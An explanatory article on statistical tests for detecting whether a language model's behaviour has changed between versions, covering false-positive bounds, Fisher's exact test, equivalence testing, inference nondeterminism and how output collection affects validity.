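# Testing whether a language model has changed, with a bounded false-positive rate

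## The problem and the statistics it needs

A language model is a program that answers a prompt by writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies keep changing these models after release. They train them further on new examples (fine-tuning), compress them to save money, move them to other machines, and sometimes offer a different model under the same name. Tests for behavioural change are statistical procedures for detecting such changes from the outputs alone. The tester has one set of answers from a reference version, the baseline model, and another from a version that may differ from it, the modified model. The tester must then decide whether the two models behave differently.

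Comparing two sets of answers line by line does not show whether the model has changed, because they differ in almost every sentence even when it hasn't. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt tends to give a new answer each time. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always take the most probable token, but answers from real servers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one unchanged open model at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. The number of requests a machine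 handles together affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally makes a different token the most probable.

The tester needs to know whether the outputs differ by more than the baseline's own outputs differ from one another, because outputs can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

### Who has to decide

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two people in this position. One works for a developer whose model has passed its safety and performance evaluations. The company keeps fine-tuning the model for particular tasks, and the team wants to hear quickly about any drastic change, above all in areas that the fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. This tester has access to both models and can tolerate some change. That tolerance is necessary because every useful update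 makes the two models differ, as *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out, so a test of strict equality will always have a difference to detect. Checking accuracy on questions with known answers can miss important changes. A medical update that rewrites a tenth of the model's legal answers will pass such a check if average accuracy stays the same. *Where Did the Update Go?* reports this pattern in medical and legal updates of two models and in ten public fine-tunes.

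The other tester is a regulator who certified a model after a long evaluation and now has access only to its interface. The regulator has to work out from the model's answers whether it is still the certified one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an audit, run three times in 13 months, in which models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the September 2025 audit, the providers had retired two of the four models it tested and withdrawn a third from the route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. For comparison, New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

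*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer is the one in the company's safety evaluations, so outsiders who want to check have to rely on the model's outputs. All nine use dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving the name through several versions.

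### A model as a source of random answers

The statistics start from a simple picture: a model is a machine that takes a prompt and returns an answer drawn at random from some distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, write it down as follows. Let π be the prompt distribution, the rule by which the tester draws prompts. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the baseline model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the modified model. The tester draws N prompts from π and collects the baseline's answers, then does the same for the modified model. The two hypotheses are

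- null hypothesis: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y;
- alternative hypothesis: the two sides differ for at least one pair.

This makes the task a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. If the modified model behaves differently only on prompts that π never produces, the null hypothesis is true and no amount of data will reveal the difference. Any claim that a model has or has not changed therefore applies only to a particular prompt distribution.

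Often the tester cares about only one trait of the text, such as toxicity. Richter and colleagues therefore give each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1 for that trait and compare the distributions of scores. Their null hypothesis also allows a tolerance, the largest difference that should not count as a change, which the tester can set to zero.

A test can wrongly reject the null hypothesis when it is true, which is a false positive, or fail to reject it when the model has changed. The false-positive rate is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and alpha is the upper limit that the tester sets for it in advance, often 0.05 by convention. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular change is present, so a test may have high power against one change and almost none against another.

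Many tests use a p-value. The tester picks a number that measures how far apart the two piles are, such as the difference in the share of toxic answers. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis, and everything else assumed in the calculation, were true. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most alpha. To keep the false-positive rate at or below alpha, the p-value has to be valid. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, call a p-value valid if, for every alpha between 0 and 1 and every state of the world that the null hypothesis allows, the probability that the p-value is at most alpha is itself at most alpha. Covering every state is the harder condition to meet. For example, the null hypothesis that two models are toxic equally often doesn't specify how often,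 so the bound has to hold whether the common rate is 1% or 40%.

### Ten toxic answers against eighteen

Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts independently, sends half to each model, and has a classifier mark each answer as toxic or not.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Modified model | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The modified model's rate looks nearly twice as high. To see how surprising that is, imagine that nothing has changed. Then the labels "baseline" and "modified" carry no information, and the 28 toxic answers could have landed in either pile. Put all 200 answers in a bag, shake it, and deal out 100 as the "modified" pile. The probability that exactly x of the 28 toxic answers end up there is

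C(28, x) · C(172, 100 − x) / C(200, 100),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For x = 18 this gives 4.38%. More extreme deals count too: 19 toxic answers have probability 2.08%, 20 have 0.82%, 21 have 0.27%, and 22 or more have 0.09% together. The sum is 7.64%. A deal that left 18 or more in the baseline pile would have been just as striking, and because the piles are the same size it is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 15.3%. This is Fisher's exact test, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. With alpha at 0.05 the tester does not reject. Against ten toxic answers from the baseline, the modified model would have had to give 21 (p = 0.049).

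Counting only increases would give a p-value of 7.6%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, hold that a one-sided p-value is right when the question is one-sided, as it is for a regulator who worries only about rising toxicity. But the tester must choose a one-sided test before counting, because waiting to see which pile is worse and then halving the p-value doubles the false-positive rate. Here the choice doesn't change the result at alpha = 0.05.

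The choice of test can also matter. The usual textbook approximation divides the difference of 0.08 by its standard error of about 0.049 to get 1.63, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 instead of 0.15. Fay and Hunsberger report that statisticians have no agreed method for this seemingly elementary problem, and that exact tests can behave oddly. In one of their examples, 5 successes in 9 against 7 in 7 gives p = 0.0496. Adding one observation to the group of seven raises the p-value above 0.05 whether that observation is a success (0.051) or a failure (0.172). Part of the reason is that counts are whole numbers. With 28 toxic answers in total, the possible p-values jump from 0.065 (19 against 9) to 0.024 (20 against 8), so a test with a 5% limit on false positives has an actual rate of 2.4% in this case. That is within the limit, but the test has less power. Fay and Hunsberger recommend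 a Fisher-type test when speed matters and a more laborious exact test when power matters.

The calculation behind the 15.3% assumes the model is unchanged, so 15.3% is not the probability that this is true, and 84.7% is not the probability that the model has changed. Misreading the number this way is common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found widespread misunderstanding in every group.

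The result also does not show that toxicity stayed the same. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value means the data are unremarkable under the null hypothesis, and that they would also be unremarkable under many other hypotheses. An approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that the data do not reject at the 5% level, runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 18. The best single estimate is still a rise of 8 points, which a report of "no change" would leave out.

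A small p-value is evidence against all the assumptions behind the calculation taken together, and "the model has not changed" is only one of them. If someone updated the toxicity classifier between the two runs, or if the tester tried a dozen scores and reported the worst, the p-value can be tiny even though the model has not changed.

### What a bound on false positives is worth

Lytsy and colleagues trace alpha to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule of conduct that would keep errors rare over many uses. Alpha is a property of the procedure, not of any one result. This suits the present problem, since both testers will use the procedure repeatedly and act on its results. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, frames the question after release as "Has the system's behavior changed?" and lists recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review,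 and suspending a feature as possible responses to an alarm. Abraham and Bucknall propose that measured drift should trigger disclosure or a fresh evaluation.

All of these cost money, especially full evaluations. Richter and colleagues see their test as a cheap screen that needs a few hundred samples and shows where a full evaluation is worth running. (Their test accumulates evidence through bets instead of p-values, but alpha still bounds the false-positive rate.) A screen saves money only if it rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed. With alpha at 0.05, a developer who screens 200 harmless versions should expect at most ten needless evaluations; without a bound, the expected number is unknown. For a regulator, an alarm also amounts to an accusation, and a stated alpha lets everyone see the maximum rate at which a provider who changed nothing would face one.

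The tester can also check the bound by running the test on two samples from the unchanged baseline. Richter and colleagues did this 24 times for each of three models, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout. That means at most one false alarm per model, which is reassuring, but 24 runs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 8%.

A bound on the false-positive rate does not limit how often a test misses a real change. A test that ignores the outputs and rejects at random 5% of the time has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, but it also detects a complete swap of the model only 5% of the time. In the toxicity example, if the true rates were 10% and 18%, Fisher's test with 100 answers from each model would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

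Low power also makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If 50 of 1,000 checks involve a real change and the test has a 30% chance of catching each one, about 15 alarms will be correct. At alpha = 0.05, the other 950 checks can produce up to about 48 false alarms on average. At that limit, roughly three in four alarms are false, even though the false-positive rate is the one the tester chose.

A result of no difference is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and it warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller supplies the genuine model, since the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

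A tester first defines what counts as a change and collects comparable outputs. The tester then chooses a test for whole answers, graded answers or single tokens, and either fixes the sample size in advance or lets the sample grow as answers come in. The next steps are to allow for small differences, plan for repeated testing over months, and work out how many samples are needed to detect a given change. If a test rejects the null hypothesis, the tester then finds out what changed and how much the guarantee covers.

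## Stating what counts as a change

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the tester has defined as "no change". *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares one of Meta's open Llama models with a compressed copy that calculates with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. On the same 25,282 benchmark questions, accuracy was 42.43% for the original and 42.48% for the copy, but on 8.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. An alarm here would be false if the tester only requires that accuracy not drop, and probably correct if the tester requires the same answers as before. Alpha limits false alarms only for the hypothesis being tested, so the tester has to choose that hypothesis before seeing any results. Testers in this field use five main hypotheses.

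### Equal outputs

The strictest null hypothesis is the one from Gao and colleagues given earlier, π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y. Even a change of wording makes it false. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of two medical answers, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If the baseline model always gave one and the modified model always gave the other, their outputs would differ, though the patient would get the same advice. Rauba and colleagues test whether outputs are equal at a single prompt, so their conclusion covers only that prompt.

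Sometimes more than one version counts as the baseline. People commonly run Llama models in either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and Gao and colleagues didn't want to accuse a company of altering a model because it had picked one of these. Their null hypothesis for commercial providers is that the outputs match the 32-bit version or the 16-bit version. They test the provider against each version and reject only if both p-values are below alpha. If the provider runs one of these versions, the p-value against that version falls below alpha with probability at most alpha, so the chance that both p-values do is also at most alpha. The bound therefore holds without any correction for running two tests. Requiring both tests to reject reduces power, because an altered model goes undetected if either test fails to reject.

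### Equal scores and equal accuracy

A tester who doesn't mind rewording can compare behaviour scores instead. Let F_P be the distribution of the baseline model's scores when the prompts come from π, and F_Q that of the modified model's scores. The hypothesis of equal scores is

F_P = F_Q.

Richter and colleagues applied it to toxicity, comparing three models with copies they had fine-tuned to remove the safety training. When toxicity is the score, the two sentences about radiation therapy count as the same answer, while a model that has started insulting people has changed.

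If the score is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average is the model's accuracy. Kübler and colleagues write γ for the accuracy of the baseline model and β for that of the modified model, and test

null hypothesis: β = γ; alternative hypothesis: β < γ.

Both models answer the same questions. Those that both get right, or both get wrong, add equally to the two accuracies, so

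γ − β = Pr(baseline right, modified wrong) − Pr(baseline wrong, modified right).

Accuracy has therefore fallen exactly when the baseline model is right on more than half of the questions on which the two models disagree. For the 8-bit copy described above, the disagreements split almost evenly. Another copy, which used 8-bit numbers only in attention (the part of the calculation that draws on earlier text), disagreed with the baseline about as often, on 9.0% of questions. But by the paper's figures, the baseline was right on about 54% of those questions. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.000017.

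This test is one-sided. If the modified model is better than the baseline, the probability of rejection is below alpha, so the false-positive bound also holds for the null hypothesis that the modified model is no worse. The test is unlikely to flag an improvement, which suits a developer checking a cheaper version but not a regulator who wants to know about any change.

With several benchmarks, the tester must also decide whether the hypothesis is about all the questions together or about each benchmark. A third copy, with 8-bit weights, lost 0.11 points over all the questions, which is not significant (p = 0.21). The test that picks the benchmark with the most significant drop, and corrects for that choice, gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of three such tests rejects. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most three times alpha, though the rate in their simulations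 was usually well below that.

### A difference within a tolerance

All these hypotheses require exact equality, which almost no deliberate update preserves. One remedy is the tolerance mentioned earlier, written ε. The tester chooses a distance D between distributions and tests

null hypothesis: D(F_P, F_Q) ≤ ε; alternative hypothesis: D(F_P, F_Q) > ε.

Setting ε to zero brings back equal scores, apart from differences that D cannot register. In one of their experiments, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, which was the distance between the toxicity scores of one Llama model under two different sampling settings. Fine-tuned versions then had to move further than that before an alarm was correct. (How to build such a test and choose ε is the subject of a later section.)

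The meaning of a tolerance ε depends on the distance D. Suppose D is the difference in average toxicity and ε is 0.01. If the toxicity score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on one answer in a hundred and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.007. The change is within the tolerance, even if those few answers are the ones the tester fears most. The tester could instead measure the share of answers scoring above 0.5, which has gone from 0 to 1%, and set ε below 1%.

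### How the hypotheses nest

If two models have equal outputs, then any fixed scoring rule gives them equal score distributions, because it works on the same material. Equal score distributions in turn have equal averages. So

equal outputs ⇒ equal score distributions ⇒ equal average scores,

and none of the arrows can be reversed. The radiation example shows this for the first. For the second, take two models with these toxicity scores:

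| Toxicity score | Baseline model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% of answers | 7% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 28% | none |
| 0.9 | none | 1% |

The toxicity scores of the baseline and the modified model both have an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.075. A tester who compares only averages and standard deviations will see no difference, however many answers they collect. But out of 10,000 answers, the modified model gives about 100 that are highly toxic, and the baseline gives none. A test of the whole distribution of scores can detect this difference, and so can a count of the answers above a high threshold.

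Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public evaluations of a compressed model and its original on the same questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different sets of questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The p-value for a change in accuracy was correctly 1.0, even though about a third of the results had changed.

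A test that rejects equal scores also rejects equal outputs at the same alpha, because models with equal outputs would have equal scores. If the test does not reject equal scores, the outputs may still have changed.

A valid test of equal scores is also a valid test of equal outputs, because equal outputs imply equal scores. The converse fails, and a valid test of equal outputs can have a false-positive rate far above alpha when used to test equal scores. Suppose the modified model only rephrases its answers, leaving their toxicity unchanged. A powerful test of equal outputs will correctly reject nearly every time, but a tester who reports each rejection as a change in toxicity will be wrong nearly every time, whatever alpha was.

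Even tests that aim at equal outputs often use less than the full text, because there are too many possible answers to compare their probabilities one by one. Gao and colleagues point out that a test using only a coarse feature, such as whether an answer passes an automatic check, can measure a distance of zero even when the outputs differ. Rauba and colleagues compare answers by similarity of meaning, so they interpret a failure to reject as "no detectable shift in meaning".

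### Showing that a model has not changed

We cannot certify a model by testing any of the hypotheses so far, because a failure to reject, as in the toxicity example, may only mean that the sample is too small. Taking such a failure as proof of "no difference" is one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

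To certify sameness, the tester has to swap the hypotheses:

null hypothesis: D(F_P, F_Q) ≥ ε; alternative hypothesis: D(F_P, F_Q) < ε.

This is equivalence testing. The tester assumes that the models differ by at least ε and tries to refute that with data, so alpha now limits the probability of certifying a model that has changed by ε or more. The tolerance ε has to be above zero, because every distance is at least zero and the assumption could otherwise never be refuted. *Making 'null effects' informative* makes the general point that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without examining the entire population. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives psychologists the usual advice, which is to set the tolerance in advance to the smallest difference that would matter.

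The standard way to show that two models are equivalent is to run two one-sided tests. Let Δ be the difference between the models in, say, the share of toxic answers, and let the margin m be the largest difference the tester will ignore. The null hypothesis has two halves, Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m. The tester tests each half at level alpha and declares the models equivalent only after rejecting both. As with the two permitted versions of Llama, requiring both rejections keeps the overall error at alpha without a correction for running two tests. Berger and Hsu use this principle in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* to unify the tests that drug regulators apply to generic medicines. With alpha at 0.05, the method amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and m.

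In the earlier example, with 10 toxic answers in 100 against 18 in 100, the tester could not reject "no change". With a margin of 2 percentage points, the tester also cannot certify that any increase is within the margin, because the 90% interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 16 points. If there were instead 10,000 answers from each model, with 10% and 11% toxic, an ordinary test would find a difference (p = 0.02), but the 90% interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7 points, which is inside the margin. The model would have changed, but by too little to matter under the tester's own definition. Both tests can reject because they have different null hypotheses.

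That happened in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models that scored above the floor performed equivalently in the two languages, within a margin of 10 points. On the puzzles that existed in matched pairs, an ordinary test still found differences of at most 4.8 points for four of these models.

Failing to reject in an ordinary test doesn't establish equivalence, even if the test had enough power to catch a difference that mattered. Drug companies relied on this reasoning, called the power approach, for years. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, gives an example in which two drugs count as equivalent if their averages differ by no more than 20 units. If a small study finds a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6, the power approach declares the drugs equivalent. If a more precise study finds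 the same difference with a standard error of 2, it doesn't, because the ordinary test now detects the difference. The two one-sided tests give the opposite, sensible verdict in both cases. The power approach also doesn't keep the error rate at alpha. With alpha set to 5%, the chance of passing drugs that differ by the full 20 units can reach 9.6% in a medium-sized study and approaches 20% as studies grow.

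Most people who release compressed language models don't even use the shortcut. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also applied both kinds of test to the 1,707 public evaluations, with a margin of 2 accuracy points. Among the older ones, made by volunteers with models from 2023, 5% could be certified, 27% showed a detectable difference, and 69% allowed neither conclusion. Among newer releases from one company, which were compressed more gently, the share that could be certified rose to 17%. The undecided share also rose, to 78%, because smaller differences are harder to detect and the evaluations were still too small to rule out a 2-point difference.

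A one-sided version, the non-inferiority test, is enough for someone who only fears a loss of quality. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) writes it as

null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ; alternative hypothesis: d > −Δ,

where d is the new model's performance minus the old one's and Δ is here the margin. Compare this with Kübler and colleagues' hypothesis, where the new model passes unless the data show that it is worse. Here it fails unless the data show that it isn't much worse. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used such a test on programming models compressed to about 4 bits per number, with a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks. The model with 3 billion parameters passed easily (p < 0.001). Those with 1.5 and 7 billion both came out at p = 0.051 and just missed the 5% level. They may be as good as their originals, but the experiment did not establish it.

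Certifying equivalence is harder for whole distributions than for averages. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) bases its tests on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from average similarities within and between samples. One version sets its threshold with a normal approximation and certifies equivalence too often when the margin or the sample is small. The other sets its threshold by resampling the data, which kept the error under control in the paper's experiments but reduced power. The theory is for numeric vectors, so a tester would first have to convert the model's answers to vectors and would certify only what those vectors capture.

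### What every hypothesis holds fixed

P(y | x) and Q(y | x) describe two models under particular conditions, and the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed given those conditions.

The prompts are one of the fixed conditions. Gao and colleagues tested the company Fireworks' version of a Llama 3.1 model on three kinds of prompt. It passed when the task was to continue a Wikipedia paragraph and failed on programming problems and on general instructions. The last two tasks also allowed answers five times as long, and the maximum length of an answer is another fixed condition. The results don't contradict each other, because each hypothesis has its own π.

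P also includes sampling settings, such as the temperature, and any text placed around the user's prompt, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of every conversation). Richter and colleagues used a distance of 0.0038 as a tolerance, which came entirely from changing the sampling settings on an unchanged model. In the same paper, adding a few worked examples to a translation prompt moved the scores by 0.0072, nearly twice as far. If a provider edits the system prompt, the hypothesis of equal outputs becomes false even though the model is the same, so rejecting it is not a false positive.

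The hardware and software that run a model can also change its answers. When Kübler and colleagues ran their baseline model again, 1.3% of the questions flipped between right and wrong. Changing the software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of them. None of these runs showed a significant loss of accuracy, so the hypothesis that accuracy is unchanged can still hold despite such differences, while the hypothesis that the exact outputs are unchanged may not.

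For scores, the scoring rule must also stay the same. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 23% to 57% on the same output.

### Matching the hypothesis to the purpose

The choice of null hypothesis also determines whether scarce data favors the provider or the regulator. With ten answers from each model, a tester can seldom reject the null hypothesis. If it is equality or a small difference, nearly every modified model passes. If it is a difference of at least ε, nearly every model fails, including an unchanged one. A regulator who has to prove that a provider broke a promise needs the first kind of null hypothesis. A regulator who can require the provider to show that the certified model is still in place can use the second kind, which gives the provider a reason to supply more data.

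| Purpose | Null hypothesis | Error that alpha limits | Error that alpha does not limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check: is this still the same model? | Equal outputs | Accusing a provider whose outputs are unchanged | Passing a model that someone has swapped or altered |
| Regression check: has the update made the model worse? | Equal accuracy, or no lower | Blocking an update that lost no accuracy | Releasing an update that did lose accuracy |
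| Drift alarm: has behaviour moved too far? | Distance at most ε | Raising an alarm, at a given check, over a change within the tolerance | Missing a change larger than the tolerance |
| Certification: is the model close enough to the approved one? | Distance at least ε | Certifying a model that has changed by ε or more | Refusing a model that has not changed |

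## Collecting comparable outputs from the two models

The p-value of 15.3% in the toxicity example came from pooling 200 answers and treating every way of splitting them into two groups as equally likely. This assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels "baseline" and "modified" leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Under the null hypothesis, the real split is then equally likely to be any of the possible ones, so the chance that it falls among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. Permutation tests apply the same reasoning to other measures of difference. A test that allows a tolerance can't rely on this exact symmetry, but it also needs outputs collected in the same way, because any difference in collection adds to the measured distance between the models.

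Exchangeability depends on how the tester collects the outputs, as well as on the null hypothesis about the two models. Gao and colleagues satisfy this condition by using the same sampling settings for both models and drawing a separate prompt from the prompt distribution for each observation. When both models answer the same prompts, the model labels need only be interchangeable within each prompt.

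### Why an unchanged model varies at temperature 0

The answers to the Feynman prompt varied because computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

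The variation comes mainly from batching, in which the server handles several users' requests together. The same batch would give the same answers every time, but a user can't see or control who else is sending requests. Thinking Machines show that a commonly cited cause, the cores of a graphics chip (GPU) adding their results in the unpredictable order they finish, is not the main one. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one chip, gave results identical to the last bit, and a model producing text needs no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to batching.

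This variation can be avoided, but inference becomes slower. When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. Serving 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS has since built deterministic inference into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Even then, the answers repeat only on the same hardware and software. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size and hardware affect reasoning models most, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

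Rounding noise does not break exchangeability if both models face the same mix of loads and machines, because it then affects both sets of outputs alike. It can break exchangeability if a tester queries the baseline on a quiet night and the modified model at midday. Sending requests to the two models in random order over the same hours prevents this.

### Different hosts, settings and dates

Two companies can run the same model and still produce different outputs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries at temperature 0 to several commercial services offering two small open models, and compared the answers with those from their own copies. The answers never matched exactly. Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave its tokens, also shifted slightly when they changed only the serving software or the type of GPU. They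 add that Gao and colleagues' distance can be large between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, and conclude that users can't fully trust such tests. That conclusion needs some care, because an outsider can't confirm that the provider was running an unaltered copy. The evidence does show that a rejection when comparing two hosts is not enough to accuse one of them of swapping the model.

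Sometimes outputs differ because of text the user never sees. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) checked five public hosts of a Llama 3.1 model against a trusted copy. Two of the three hosts that diverged most used an older version of the chat template, the fixed text a host wraps around each message, with an older system prompt. The authors think this explains much of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether such differences should count as changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count every systematic difference, including new hardware, because any of them can affect applications and research. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide. They treated runs on different GPUs as harmless, but for one model they left a serving program out of the harmless set because it changed the results about as much as a form of compression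 did. A tester has to decide before collecting data, because the decision determines which alarms are false.

Sampling settings can make outputs hard to compare when the host does not reveal them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that four of 11 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave users only partial control of settings such as temperature. If a service's benchmark score is lower than expected and its temperature is unknown, the tester can't tell whether the host is sampling more randomly or running a cheaper model.

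Outputs stored months ago reflect the conditions under which they were collected, which may since have changed. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) every hour for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. One provider told them that it makes changes regularly. Testers may also become unable to repeat the original collection. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter, so testers with a baseline of one-token answers could no longer collect matching ones there.

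If the baseline model is still available, the tester should collect both samples at the same time on the same system. A regulator often has only the baseline model's stored outputs. A change anywhere between the prompt and the answer can then trigger an alarm, so an alarm is a reason to ask the provider what changed. The regulator should also rescore the old answers with the current grader, since an automated grader can change too.

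### Different wording

The prompts must be identical, down to the punctuation. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harmless rewording can matter. In a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, paraphrasing one sentence of each question without changing its meaning changed 14.1% of the model's answers. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9%, which was not significantly different, so that result is not clear evidence of gender bias. When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as the comparison in an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still found an effect, and about six would be expected by chance at a 5% significance level.

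The same method found a clear gender bias in a task where a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it does not hide every effect. Tidying up a prompt template can be mistaken for a change in the model. If the prompts have to be worded differently, the tester needs to know how far the baseline's answers move when only the wording changes.

### Twenty prompts with fifty answers each

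Collecting many answers to a few prompts is convenient, but it can invalidate the bound on the false-positive rate. Suppose a tester draws 20 prompts for the baseline model and another 20 for the modified model from the same distribution, collects 50 answers to each prompt, and treats the 1,000 answers per model as independent observations. Suppose also that the two models behave identically, giving toxic answers 30% of the time on one prompt in five and 5% of the time on the others, for an average of 10%.

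If the answers were independent, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the test would reject when the difference exceeded 2.6 points. But by chance, one pile may contain six of the sensitive prompts and the other only two, which alone puts the rates 5 points apart. The actual standard error is 3.4 points, so the test rejects about 44% of the time.

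The general rule is that clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Here ρ is 0.010 / 0.090 = 0.11, so the factor is about 6.4, and the 1,000 answers are worth about 155 independent ones. The table gives the false-positive rate of the same naive test, with alpha at 0.05, for other ways of collecting the data.

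| Prompts per model | Answers per prompt | Answers per model | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 68% |

Collecting more answers to the same 20 prompts makes the problem worse. The test's calculated precision rises with the total number of answers, but the random error from the choice of prompts stays the same.

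Giving both models the same 20 prompts removes the luck of which prompts each one gets, provided that the null hypothesis is equal outputs on those 20 prompts. Gao and colleagues use 25 fixed openings of Wikipedia paragraphs as their entire prompt distribution, so each result applies only to those 25. They repeated their simulations with ten different sets.

The problem returns if the tester makes a claim about new prompts. Suppose an update raises toxicity from 10% to 15% on half of all prompts and lowers it to 5% on the other half. Average toxicity over the prompt distribution is unchanged, so the hypothesis of equal averages is true. With 20 shared prompts and 50 answers per prompt from each model, a test that treats the answers as independent rejects that hypothesis about 13% of the time, because the 20 prompts rarely split evenly between the two halves. With 500 answers per prompt, it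 rejects about 49% of the time.

The remedy is to compute one number for each prompt, the modified model's share of toxic outputs minus the baseline's, and to test the 20 differences. Flipping the sign of a difference is the same as swapping the two models' labels for that prompt. The test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and approximate if they only average zero.

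Outputs can also be correlated because their prompts share the same wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, simulated a market survey in which a model played shoppers and said whether they would buy a product. They split 50 wordings of the same message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Any rejection was a false positive, since the product was the same. With 50 shoppers and alpha at 0.05, the sign test, a standard method that treats shoppers as independent, rejected between 31% and 72% of the time for nine of the ten models. The tenth always answered yes. In larger surveys the rate exceeded 80%. All the shoppers read the same few wordings, and a wording that made one shopper more likely to say yes tended to have the same effect on the others.

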